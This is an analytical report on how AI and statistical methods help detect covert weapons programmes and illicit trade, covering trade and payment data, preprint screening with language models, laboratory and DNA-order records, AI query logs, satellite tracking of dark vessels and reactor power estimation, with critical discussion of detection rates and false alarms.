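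If each of the 50 alarms was a separate company, 8% of the flagged companies (four of 50) were listed. That is far better than picking importers at random, and the unlisted companies were not necessarily innocent. But NTI and C4ADS did not report a detection probability for the pilot. They published an illustrative chart instead of counting how many of the known buyers' shipments had errors high enough to attract attention, which would have given a rough estimate.

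The training method also complicates the result. A network usually rebuilds records from its training data better than records it has never seen, so the known buyers' shipments might have had higher errors partly because the engineers had left them out. The engineers could have checked this by also leaving out some ordinary companies and comparing the two groups, but the report mentions no such test. Conversely, any undiscovered covert buyer was in the training data as an example of normal trade.

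Arterburn and colleagues had not yet tested the autoencoder on regularly updated data, or studied how buyers might change their behaviour to defeat it. Their results therefore do not support their suggestion that in future it may be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection.

### More recent searches of trade data

*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) used anomaly detection to look for possible violations of the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random points. Unusual records take fewer splits to separate from the rest than ordinary ones do. Combined with other checks, such as a search for vague descriptions of goods, this method flagged 1,288 high-priority shipments in 100,000 trade records. Customs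 officers would need to review the flagged shipments, and their number doesn't measure how much smuggling the method can find.

Other researchers study whole countries. Scheckenhofer and colleagues (2025) looked for evasion of the sanctions on Russia by examining which countries re-exported military goods. After the war in Ukraine began, three countries they class as friendly to Russia (Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan) were 8 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to re-export these goods to Russia. This is good evidence that sanctioned goods were getting through, but a customs officer would need company records to know which shipment to stop.

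Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, used machine learning to identify which traded goods help predict the risk of nuclear proliferation. A tariff code for explosives was the most informative, ahead of codes for inorganic bases and a type of pump. Nuclear reactors and their parts ranked lower. An analyst might use such a ranking to decide which goods deserve attention, but explosives also have ordinary buyers, such as mines and quarries.

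All these searches depend on what traders and governments choose to record. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), a paper on statistical methods for detecting customs fraud, describes how importers declare steel as machinery parts to avoid duties, understate the value of goods, or send them through a third country to hide their origin. Governments may also manipulate official trade statistics to conceal sanctioned trade. The baseline would then be false, and an honest shipment might stand out against it.

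### Deciding whether an item needs a licence

Export licensing offices also have to decide whether an item is on a control list. A company that wants to export a fermenter, for example, sends in the fermenter's specifications, and an official compares them with the list. Many offices have fallen behind as trade has grown and the lists have lengthened.

In *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann and Héau found that only a few licensing authorities had announced that they were using AI. Customs services seemed to be adopting it faster, to assign tariff codes and to choose which goods to inspect. The most concrete example from a licensing authority was South Korea's IXCRS, a system that makes a first classification of the many items that go into nuclear power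 plants and research reactors.

Language models can read a long technical document in seconds. But in another SIPRI paper, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) write that publicly available models frequently misclassify products, even when the user supplies the legislation and the control list. They attribute this to the rules' several layers of conditions and exceptions.

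An export rule might cover fermenters above a certain size only if they can contain dangerous microbes, and exempt those for food production unless the buyer is in one of six countries. To apply the rule correctly, an AI model has to work out which exception belongs to which condition. A mistake either makes an exporter apply for a licence it does not need or lets a sensitive machine leave without anyone checking the buyer.

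The SIPRI paper claims that errors are frequent, but it gives no error rate and does not name the models. It cites a German trade agency's account of an export control conference. The problem is plausible, but newer models may well handle such rules better.

Some companies and research institutes avoid the difficulty by having a researcher or engineer answer a series of questions about the product in the software, which then sends doubtful cases to compliance staff. Australia's defence department offers the public an AI assistant that explains its export rules, but warns that the answers may be inaccurate or incomplete. Licensing offices could train their own models on past applications, but the law may not let them use exporters' data this way. According to both SIPRI papers, a human official should always make the final decision.

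Most of this work helps honest exporters comply with the rules and does little to expose covert buyers. A front company can order a correctly classified machine and lie about what it is for. Brockmann and Héau propose a use closer to detection, which is training a model to flag applications that resemble earlier ones with forged documents or false classifications. They add that buyers could also use AI to get around the authorities' systems.

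### Money laundering and Project Hertha

Automated detection is much more common in banking, because in most countries banks are responsible for watching their customers' transactions for signs of crime. When the software raises an alert, bank staff investigate. If the case still looks suspicious, they may report it to a national financial intelligence unit.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) cites research suggesting that at many banks as many as 95% of alerts may be false. It also cites an estimate from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds. Neither figure measures how many alerts led to a prosecution. The Europol figure concerns money, and some of the unrecovered money may have raised alerts that came too late or that nobody followed up. Still, these are poor results after many years of compulsory monitoring,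 on which banks reportedly spend more than $200 billion a year.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran Project Hertha with the Bank of England to test how much money laundering banks and a payment system operator could detect alone and together. Launderers often move money through accounts at several banks, each of which sees only its own customers. The operator of the payment system between the banks can follow the money from one to another, but in Hertha it saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts.

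No real dataset had the labels the team needed, so it made an artificial one. It used AI models trained on anonymised bank data to simulate a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. Then it added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. In one type, many accounts pay into a single account, and in another, the money moves in a circle. About 1% of the accounts were illicit.

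The team trained the main models on labelled examples of seven types of scheme from the first nine months, then tested them on finding those types in the last three months. It gave them no examples of the other three types, to test how well they detected new schemes. It also tested an anomaly-detection model that used no labelled examples. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest. The table gives the share of illicit accounts that each approach found.

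| Approach | Known types | New types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| Payment system without labelled examples | 8% | 5% | 6% |

The BIS Innovation Hub describes the benefit of collaboration in Project Hertha as a 12% improvement, from 44% to 49%. In a group of 100,000 accounts with 1,000 illicit ones, each approach would flag 1,000. Banks alone would catch 440 illicit accounts and flag 560 innocent ones. With the payment system's help, they would catch 490 and flag 510 innocent ones, a modest gain of 50 accounts. The Hub's earlier project, Aurora, reported a threefold improvement in accuracy, but it compared its method with the simple rules that banks use today, whereas the imaginary banks in Hertha already had good machine learning models.

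A more cautious setting made the alarms much more reliable. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the alarms were false. When it flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% were false. (Hertha calls this the false positive rate. It is the share of alarms that are wrong, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts that raise an alarm.)

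Because the schemes were artificial, the models had to find patterns that experts already knew how to describe. Some of the new types also resembled types in the training data. One moved money in the same pattern as one training type and shared several warning signs with another, such as new accounts and dealings with risky countries. Real launderers may be more inventive, so the 41% for new types is probably higher than it would be in practice.

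The weak result without labelled examples is discouraging for weapons monitoring. Between 92% and 95% of that model's alarms were false, even though one account in a hundred was illicit, and companies that buy for secret weapons programmes are surely much rarer. The model was an isolation forest, and a different method might have done better. But banks can use the results of their investigations to improve their models, whereas somebody looking for a hidden weapons programme may have no confirmed cases to use.

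Hertha also did not explicitly simulate business accounts or test cross-border payment systems. A front company buying laboratory equipment abroad would probably use both.

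## Searching scientific papers, laboratory records and DNA orders

Trade and payment records show what an institute buys but reveal little about the research its scientists do. Analysts can learn about that research from published papers, the laboratory's internal records, or the companies that make DNA for it. Papers are the easiest to obtain, but a covert programme can easily control them because its managers decide what the staff may publish.

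### Screening papers with a language model

Biologists often post papers on the website bioRxiv before a journal has reviewed them. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen these preprints for *dual-use research of concern*, the American government's term for legitimate research that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm.

The researchers collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only the titles and abstracts. First, a simple program searched these for words on a list, including the names of dangerous microbes, toxins and chemical weapons. The list came from American policy on dual-use research and from the controls of the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate their export rules for chemical and biological goods. The program kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

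This filter takes little computing power but is crude. Its list includes influenza A virus and foot-and-mouth disease virus, so it keeps many ordinary papers on flu and cattle. Sharma and colleagues expected this and relied on the language model to discard the irrelevant ones. It is more serious if the filter discards a relevant paper because the paper uses terms that aren't on the list, since that paper never reaches the model.

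GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, then scored the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 papers on 17 criteria, from 0 for no evidence to 5 for explicit evidence. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, such as making a pathogen more harmful or resistant to treatment. Three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered technical details that might help somebody misuse the work. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, because the order can influence the scores. Sharma and colleagues averaged the three scores for each criterion and flagged a paper if any average reached 3.

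They flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%. Of these, 142 met a pandemic criterion, 114 a dual-use criterion and 53 a criterion on technical detail. Some papers met more than one kind of criterion, and 13 met all three. If the same share held for the 1,361 papers that the model did not judge, the total would be about 550, or 1% of all the preprints. This estimate is rough because the newest papers are not a random sample.

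The instructions defined a score of 3 as clear evidence from context or partial direct evidence, so the model could flag a paper for what its choice of experiment implied, even if the paper reported no worrying result.

### How reliable the flags are

Nobody had labelled the papers beforehand, so Sharma and colleagues could not measure a detection probability or a false alarm rate. Instead, they tested the method on papers that should have scored close to zero. They took 500 random preprints that the word filter had rejected and 500 from a website used mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science. The average score across all 17 criteria was 0.02 for the rejected biology papers and 0.001 for the papers from the website, compared with 1.16 for the papers that had passed the filter.

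The model therefore seldom rated irrelevant work as dangerous. But this test is a poor guide to how much the filter missed. The filter rejected 50,352 papers, and if 100 of them deserved a flag, a random sample of 500 would contain only about one. Sharma and colleagues also showed that the model's scores differed from random ones, but a program that always answered zero would pass that test too.

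A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the papers that had passed the filter an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. Sharma and colleagues present the scores as evidence that the method can tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but such a large gap suggests that the number of papers flagged depends heavily on which model scores them.

They also measured how well each model agreed with itself over the three runs, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

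α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between runs, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria (one only after rounding) and 0.80 on none.

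The model's agreement between runs was lowest on details relevant to turning an agent into a weapon (0.40) and on ways to make or acquire one (0.33), which are probably the criteria a weapons analyst would care about most. This may be partly because such details are rare. When nearly every score is zero, little disagreement is expected by chance, so a few differences between runs are enough to lower alpha. Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were right, since a model can make the same mistake three times.

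The study is a work in progress and contains some inconsistencies. It reports that gpt-oss-120b reached 0.67 or higher on ten criteria, but only five of the values it lists are that high. It also uses different names for several criteria. For example, the criterion called "altered host range" in the instructions to the model is called "enhanced transmissibility" in the reliability results. Sharma and colleagues plan to compare the scores with expert judgements, which would be the most useful next step. Newer models may score more consistently.

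### What a flag means

Researchers had posted the flagged papers publicly, and Sharma and colleagues do not suggest that any of these researchers did anything wrong. One flagged paper was a study of a bat virus related to the virus that causes COVID-19. It described how the bat virus enters cells and evades their defences, and it scored above 3 on three criteria. Its purpose was to understand how such viruses might spread to people, which is hard to study without describing those mechanisms.

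A flagged paper is very weak evidence of a covert weapons programme. Suppose 20% of infectious disease institutes post at least one flagged paper a year. If institutes with a hidden programme do so equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a flag gives an analyst no reason to suspect one institute more than another. The ratio may be below 1, since an institute with something to hide has reason to avoid publishing alarming abstracts.

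Screening is more useful for finding out who can do what. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a paper for NTI, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) distinguish a state's capacity (its buildings, equipment, staff and money) from its capability (what its people know how to do) and its intent. Scientific papers can reveal a lot about capacity and capability. Intent is much harder to determine, but Stiefel and colleagues think that a lasting mismatch between an institute's stated goals and its activities can provide some evidence of it.

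One proposal is to use language software to follow changes in an institute's research topics, and to study who publishes with whom. For example, an institute that says it works on crop diseases might begin to publish with specialists in airborne human infections. Software could detect this in thousands of institutes at once, which no team of readers could do. An analyst would still have to find the reason for the change, because the institute may simply have hired a new head of department.

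### Silence as evidence

Secret research may also leave a gap in the literature if the scientists doing it used to publish. The best-known person to notice such a gap was Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger.

Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941, when most physicists moved to war work. Flyorov wanted to restart it but could not persuade his colleagues or the government. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flyorov then found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

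He was right about the Americans, though it is unclear whether his letter would have made a difference on its own. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible, along with information about a German project. Stalin's government consulted several scientists, without telling them about the intelligence, before Stalin decided to go ahead.

Flyorov had good reason to take the gap seriously. The discovery of fission in 1938 had set off a rush of research, so he could expect a steady supply of papers, and he knew the field well enough to notice that they were missing. The gap also extended across a whole country's journals, which made it harder to explain than a gap from a single laboratory, which might have stopped publishing for many reasons.

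Even so, the silence was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding fission papers before the United States entered the war because they feared helping a German bomb project. They would have had the same reason to withhold them if their own government had never tried to build a bomb. An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to the Soviet Union in early 1942 could easily have mistaken a lack of Soviet papers for evidence of a bomb project, because Soviet nuclear physicists had left their research for other war work.

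### Flagging laboratories that stop publishing

*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published by Georgetown Security Studies Review, suggests that AI could flag "an abrupt decline in publications" from a facility normally active in a relevant field. A human analyst would then review the case, and governments could decide whether to ask a clarifying question.

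The trouble is that the output of a single laboratory varies a lot by chance. Suppose a laboratory publishes six papers a year on average, and they appear at random. The number in any one year then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability of one paper or none is

e<sup>−6</sup> × (1 + 6) ≈ 1.7%

A program that monitored 10,000 such laboratories would flag about 170 of them each year even if their work had not changed. In practice, papers often come in batches when a large project ends, so quiet years are probably more common than this estimate implies.

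A drop in publications can also have innocent causes. A grant may run out, or the senior scientist may retire and take the best students along. The laboratory may move to a new building, or change its name so that the database lists its new papers separately. A company funding the research may want to keep the results confidential until it has applied for a patent. Journals can also take a year or more to publish a paper, so the drop may reflect something that happened long before.

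A drop in publications is easier to detect across a larger group of laboratories. Suppose 50 laboratories together usually publish 300 papers a year. Random variation would typically be about √300, or 17 papers, so chance could not plausibly explain a fall to 150. But an analyst would still have to rule out causes that affect a whole field, such as a funding cut, a pandemic or a war.

An analyst can also check whether the laboratory's other activity has fallen. If it has closed or lost its funding, it should be buying less and employing fewer people. If it has stopped publishing but has kept its staff and still orders as many supplies, the gap in publications is more interesting. A confidential commercial contract would produce the same pattern, so the analyst might next look for patent applications, which Stiefel and colleagues recommend as a record of research moving towards practical use.

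Looking for scientists who have stopped publishing can only find those who once published. A programme leaves no gap in the record if it recruits people straight from university, uses a laboratory that has never published much, or lets its staff go on publishing their lawful research. Soviet institutions went on publishing biology while Biopreparat was at work, so a huge secret programme can exist alongside a large open literature. The number of papers may also become less informative, since Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a state could use AI to produce harmless-looking preprints that mask illicit research.

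This method also tends to single out the wrong countries. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that an AI system may flag open, data-rich states too often and watch others too little, a problem that also affects the national reports BWC members submit, many of which are not public. Because the method looks for sudden dips in publication records, it has many chances to flag a country whose laboratories publish thousands of papers and will rarely flag one that publishes almost nothing.

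### Laboratory records

Laboratories record much more than they publish. Many use a *laboratory information management system*, a database that stores a time-stamped entry whenever somebody takes a sample from the freezer, uses a reagent (a substance needed for an experiment) or runs a DNA sequencing machine. It may also record who entered which room. In a March 2026 SIPRI paper on biological weapons, Smith and colleagues describe how machine learning could search these entries for departures from the laboratory's normal pattern.

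For instance, an approved experiment might use 2 ml of an enzyme. If the laboratory recorded 40 such experiments in a month, it should have used 80 ml. If its stock fell by 130 ml, 50 ml is missing. The UN inspectors did the same kind of accounting with Iraq's growth medium, but a computer can do it every day for every item in the store. The software might also detect samples leaving the freezer unusually often, or an employee who normally works office hours starting to come in at night.

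Most such anomalies have ordinary explanations. Someone may have repeated a failed experiment without logging it, thrown out an expired bottle, or come in at two in the morning to feed cells. Smith and colleagues therefore want the software to flag records for a person to review, not to decide whether the laboratory has broken a rule.

Companies already use similar methods for quality control. Drug manufacturers, for example, use AI to monitor production data, predict equipment failures and catch departures from expected settings. Laboratory database suppliers such as Benchling, LabWare and STARLIMS advertise AI features for searching and reviewing data. Smith and colleagues treat these advertisements only as a sign of where the market is heading, because advertisements do not show how many laboratories have turned the features on.

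Government oversight is further behind. Inspectors still spend much of their time comparing inventories, access logs and equipment records by hand, often in different formats. They visit only occasionally, and during the COVID-19 pandemic several national regulators postponed many inspections. Software that identified the most puzzling week in a year of records would save them a lot of work. But a system trained to notice a failing incubator will not necessarily recognise weapons work, and Smith and colleagues describe proposals to use AI to detect biological weapons programmes as largely untested.

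The records are also available only if the laboratory keeps them and hands them over. This matters less when honest managers are worried about one of their staff, because an employee who secretly takes samples has to do so within a system that other people run. It matters a great deal when the managers are part of a covert programme, because they decide what the system records and can leave the secret work out.

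One proposed safeguard is a *distributed ledger*, a shared record that nobody can quietly alter. The laboratory would keep the details of an experiment private but post a short, timestamped code called a *hash* on the ledger. A computer calculates the hash from the laboratory's record, so if somebody later changes even one figure, the hash no longer matches. A ledger would have made it much harder for Iraq to "recreate" its delivery documents, but it would not have helped if Iraq had entered false deliveries in the first place.

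Inspectors who can visit a laboratory have more evidence to check. Stiefel and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare laboratory notebooks with interviews, purchasing records and the files that computer simulations leave behind. Writing a false notebook is easier than making it agree with the invoices, the door log, the computer files and the memories of everybody who worked there.

### DNA orders

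Outside suppliers also hold records of a laboratory's work that the laboratory cannot alter. Many modern biology projects begin with an order for custom DNA. The customer sends a supplier the sequence it wants, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the supplier makes the molecule. A careful supplier first screens both the sequence and the customer.

A DNA supplier's software typically screens an order by comparing its sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins. A match shows that the order resembles part of a regulated pathogen or toxin, but not why the customer wants it. A company that develops vaccines or diagnostic tests may have a good reason to order such a sequence. Dangerous microbes also share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so some matches mean very little.

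Like other kinds of list matching, this cannot recognise a new danger. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes that suppliers use AI models of biology, such as Evo 2, to estimate what an unfamiliar sequence might do, and send the riskiest orders to a person for review. It refers to earlier government research in which machine learning inferred the functions of DNA sequences with "useful accuracy", but it gives no error rate. Even a modest rate of false alarms could burden suppliers, because somebody has to examine each one while the customer waits.

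Customer screening can establish whether the buyer exists, works for the institution they name and has a plausible use for the DNA. It works well against an individual with no laboratory or a company that exists only on paper. It is less useful against a state, and would probably have cleared Biopreparat's institutes, because a state can order through a real institute with qualified staff and a long list of publications.

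A laboratory's DNA orders may be more informative together than individually. Stiefel and colleagues suggest that they could help confirm that a laboratory does the research it claims to do. If an institute says it studies plant viruses, and nearly all its orders over two years concern plant viruses, the orders support its account. If half of them concern human pathogens, somebody should ask why. Such checks would require suppliers to share data they normally keep private, partly because an order can reveal a customer's unpublished ideas.

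Each supplier also sees only its own orders. Laboratories often have good reasons to use several suppliers, such as price or speed of delivery, so each supplier may know only part of what a customer has bought. Orders that look unremarkable separately might look questionable together, a difficulty that banks also face with money launderers.

Pooling orders from different suppliers would help with this, and *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a central AI system to examine them together. Pooling could also clear innocent customers, since an order that puzzles one supplier may make sense alongside the project's other orders. But the system would have to recognise the same customer under different names, and suppliers would have to trust whoever ran it with their customers' secrets. Pooling DNA orders might bring only a modest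 improvement, as sharing risk scores did for the banks in Project Hertha.

The data would also be incomplete unless every supplier took part. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily agreed to screen orders in a common way. According to the Belfer Center, American rules have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind all private suppliers. The center recommends requiring suppliers to screen every order longer than 50 letters, check the customer, and report customers who fail the checks. Those reports would also help researchers train or test a detector, because they would be among the few records of suspicious orders that someone had investigated.

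### Questions to AI models

Scientists also send biological questions and data to AI models, and the companies that run the models keep logs. Stiefel and colleagues list these logs as a possible source for monitoring. The logs could show which DNA sequences or protein structures a laboratory submitted, when, and how often. Some of this information may also remain on the laboratory's own computers, where inspectors could look for it during a visit.

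Like DNA orders, the logs have the advantage of being held by somebody outside the laboratory. But a question is much weaker evidence than an order, because asking takes almost no effort and people ask for many reasons. Students, doctors, novelists and worried parents may all want to know how a disease spreads. Suppose an AI company receives a million biology questions a day and its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent questions. Its reviewers would then have about 1,000 false alarms every day.

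The company could reduce this number by scoring each customer's questions over several months, so that a long project would score much higher than a single odd question. But most long projects on dangerous pathogens are lawful research, so the company would also need to know who the customer is and compare their questions with the work they claim to be doing.

Another reason for AI companies to watch for dangerous questions is to stop their models from answering them. A company can do this without knowing whether the person asking works for a weapons programme. If it refuses a doubtful request from an honest scientist, the scientist loses some time and may be annoyed. Falsely suspecting an institute of making weapons could do far more harm, so a detector accurate enough for refusing requests may not be accurate enough for accusing anyone.

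The Belfer Center describes the safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary and not standardised. If companies define a dangerous question differently, nobody can usefully compare or add up their alarm counts. The logs also cover only the models that these companies run, so they exclude any model that a laboratory runs on its own computers.

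## Watching sites, ships and power use from outside

Managers of a covert programme can withhold or falsify its records, but they have less control over the heat, noise and vibration it produces. A ship reflects radar even when its captain has switched off the radio. Satellites can pick up some of these signals without anyone's permission, and sensors near a site can pick up others. AI helps separate them from other signals in the area. Researchers have tried or proposed this for ships, nuclear reactors, small nuclear tests and AI data centres, and it works far better for some than for others.

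### Ships that do not broadcast their position

Many ships carry an *automatic identification system* (AIS), a radio device that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed so that other ships can avoid it. A ship that does not appear in public AIS data is called a *dark vessel*. Some captains switch off AIS to fish illegally or carry sanctioned oil, but law-abiding ships can also be missing from the data, because the rules exempt many ships and satellites receive the signals poorly in some waters.

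The founding study of dark vessels worldwide, *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), came from Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps activity at sea. It used five years of images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, whose radar works at night and through cloud. The images covered a little over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

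Their program first looked for bright spots on the water. It compared each pixel with the sea around it and flagged the pixel if

*x* > *μ* + *nσ*

where *x* is the pixel's brightness, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding sea, and *n* sets how unusual the pixel has to be. If the sea has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and *n* is 22, the pixel must be brighter than 54. This is a baseline search with a new baseline for every patch of water, so rough seas do not fill the map with imaginary ships. The researchers changed *n* several times, between 14 and 24, because the satellites' images changed over the years.

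A neural network then rejected the false bright spots and estimated the length of the rest. On test images, it correctly determined whether there was an object 97.5% of the time, and its typical error in length was 22 metres, about one pixel.

The next step was to match the ships in the images with AIS broadcasts. A ship rarely broadcasts at the exact moment a satellite passes, so the program estimated the ship's position at that moment from its earlier and later broadcasts. It scored each possible pair of broadcast and bright spot by multiplying the probability that the ship was at that place, the probability that radar would have detected it, and a factor for how well the ship's length agreed with the spot's. The length factor makes a match between a 200-metre tanker and a spot that looks 20 metres long very unlikely, even if the tanker may have been close to the spot.

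Paolo and colleagues estimated that radar should have detected 17 million broadcasting ships over the whole period, so they set the minimum score for a match at the level that produced 17 million matches. This gets the total about right, but it does not guarantee that any particular match is correct.

On average, about 63,300 vessels were in the area at any moment, and about 30,000 of them were not publicly tracked. The untracked share was 72% to 76% for industrial fishing vessels and 21% to 30% for other vessels.

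The method detected more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The rate fell steeply below 25 metres, and it missed most boats under 15 metres. Ships less than a kilometre apart were also harder to detect. To estimate false detections, the researchers counted spots in remote waters where they expected few dark vessels. Even if all of those spots were false, only about 2% of all detections would be false. Radar also misplaces fast-moving objects, so a car on a coastal motorway can appear in the sea more than a kilometre from the road. The researchers removed about 1% of their detections for this reason.

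The division into fishing and other vessels is less certain. The network classified each ship using its estimated length and 11 maps of its surroundings, including water depth, temperature, distance from port and how many other vessels were usually there, but not the ship's shape. It was right 90.5% of the time on vessels whose identity was known from AIS, but the researchers needed it for vessels without AIS, which may behave differently. They expected it to mistake some fishing vessels for other ships in places such as Southeast Asia. The range of 72% to 76% reflects different assumptions about the proportion of fishing vessels and does not account for all of these errors.

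The results are most convincing for whole fleets. West of the Korean Peninsula, the study found the densest fishing in the world between 2017 and 2019, none of which appeared on earlier maps. The activity peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. Radar errors or poor reception could not easily explain that pattern.

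### From dark vessels to suspicious ones

Researchers have since found many more dark vessels. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* describes a newer map, made from ordinary optical images, that shows about three times as many vessels as the radar did, including wooden and fibreglass boats that reflect radar weakly. But optical satellites need daylight and clear skies. The organisation is now trying sharper images from the company Planet to find some of the more than 2 million small fishing boats that rarely use AIS. According to Vargas Poulsen (2026), in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*, a boat 5 to 10 metres long covers only a handful of pixels in these images, and the detector easily confuses it with glint, whitecaps or another boat's wake.

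Two 2025 studies in *Science* applied the satellite method to marine protected areas and seemed to contradict each other. The first, summarised in UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*, examined areas that ban industrial fishing and found little or none. The 455 areas with the most frequent images averaged one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres. The second, *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025), found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas.

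The two studies disagree much less than they appear to. They covered different years and areas, and they also measured different things. An area may have very few fishing vessels and still have had one at some point over several years. In the first study, three-quarters of the 455 areas had at least one detection. Both studies found that tracking data alone would have missed most of the vessels, almost 90% in the first and 67% in the second.

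A dark vessel is more suspicious where the law requires it to broadcast. The European Union requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres, but the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* reports that many vessels there are dark too. A program that misjudges length by 22 metres cannot be used to determine whether a boat exceeds the 15-metre limit. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) addresses a similar problem by training a network to estimate a ship's type and tonnage from radar images, and so whether it should be broadcasting. No large public collection of radar images labelled with tonnage exists, so the researchers had to combine training data from several sources.

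Matching can also find broadcasts from places where there is no ship. In April 2023 an oil tanker linked to North Korea, the New Konk, stopped transmitting in the East China Sea. Ten days later its signal put it off southern China. Hastings, Hasani and Goh (2026), in *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet*, found it in a satellite image and established that it had never moved. It was preparing to deliver sanctioned oil. A false position is much stronger evidence than silence, because a broken radio or poor reception would not normally produce one.

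One image shows a dark vessel at only one moment, so investigators also want to recognise the vessel in later images. Schuler (2026) reports in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* that Kpler, which sells shipping data, has arranged to buy daily images from Airbus for this kind of work. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes a program that runs on a satellite and matches ships between two images by their size and position. Off Dakar, in Senegal, it matched eight of ten ships whose identity AIS confirmed, and found one dark vessel in both images. It considered only ships longer than 60 metres, and ten ships are too few to give a reliable success rate.

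Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency* says the organisation helped bring about more than 400 actions in 2025 against vessels involved in illicit activity. It does not say how many of those actions began with a satellite detection.

### The power of a nuclear reactor

A reactor has to get rid of its heat, so anyone who can measure its cooling system can estimate its power output. This matters for safeguards because a reactor's power and running time limit how much plutonium it can make. A state might declare that a reactor is running at half power, or is shut down, while using it to irradiate undeclared uranium.

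The US Department of Energy has tested this kind of monitoring at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in a project called MINOS (Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios). Researchers placed sensors around the laboratory's High Flux Isotope Reactor, which produces 85 megawatts of heat, and around a neighbouring reprocessing facility. *Predicting the Power Level of a Nuclear Reactor by Combining Multiple Modalities* (Flynn, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the sensors recorded about a year of operations. The ordinary background includes the weather, other machinery on the site, and the reactor's own pumps and fans switching on and off.

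Rao, Greulich and colleagues (2020), in *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements*, started from a simple physical rule:

power ≈ *B* × flow rate × (*T*<sub>out</sub> − *T*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *T*<sub>out</sub> is the temperature of the cooling water as it carries heat away from the reactor, *T*<sub>in</sub> is its temperature when it returns from the cooling towers, and *B* is a constant that depends on the plant. If the flow doubles and the temperature difference stays the same, the reactor is producing twice as much power. The sensors could not measure the flow directly, so the researchers estimated it from the activity of four pumps and four fans.

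In one reactor study, small infrared cameras monitored the pipes and machinery, three sensors recorded very low sounds, and clamps measured the current in power lines. Machine learning models then related these measurements to the reactor's known power.

The reactor normally runs at full power for about 20 days and then shuts down, so a year of ordinary data contains few examples of intermediate power levels. For this experiment, the operators spent several hours in November 2018 raising the power to 10% and lowering it again three times, then increasing it in steps to full power.

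The estimate from the fans' electric current alone had an error of 16.5%. Using only the temperature difference measured by a single infrared camera pointed at the right pipes, the error was 5.1%. The best combination of all the sensors lowered it to 3.47%, which is about 3 MW if the figure is a percentage of full power.

This is a good result for checking a declared reactor, though the test was fairly easy. Rao and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the data into five parts, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. All five parts came from the same reactor on the same day, so the test could not show how well the models would work in a different season.

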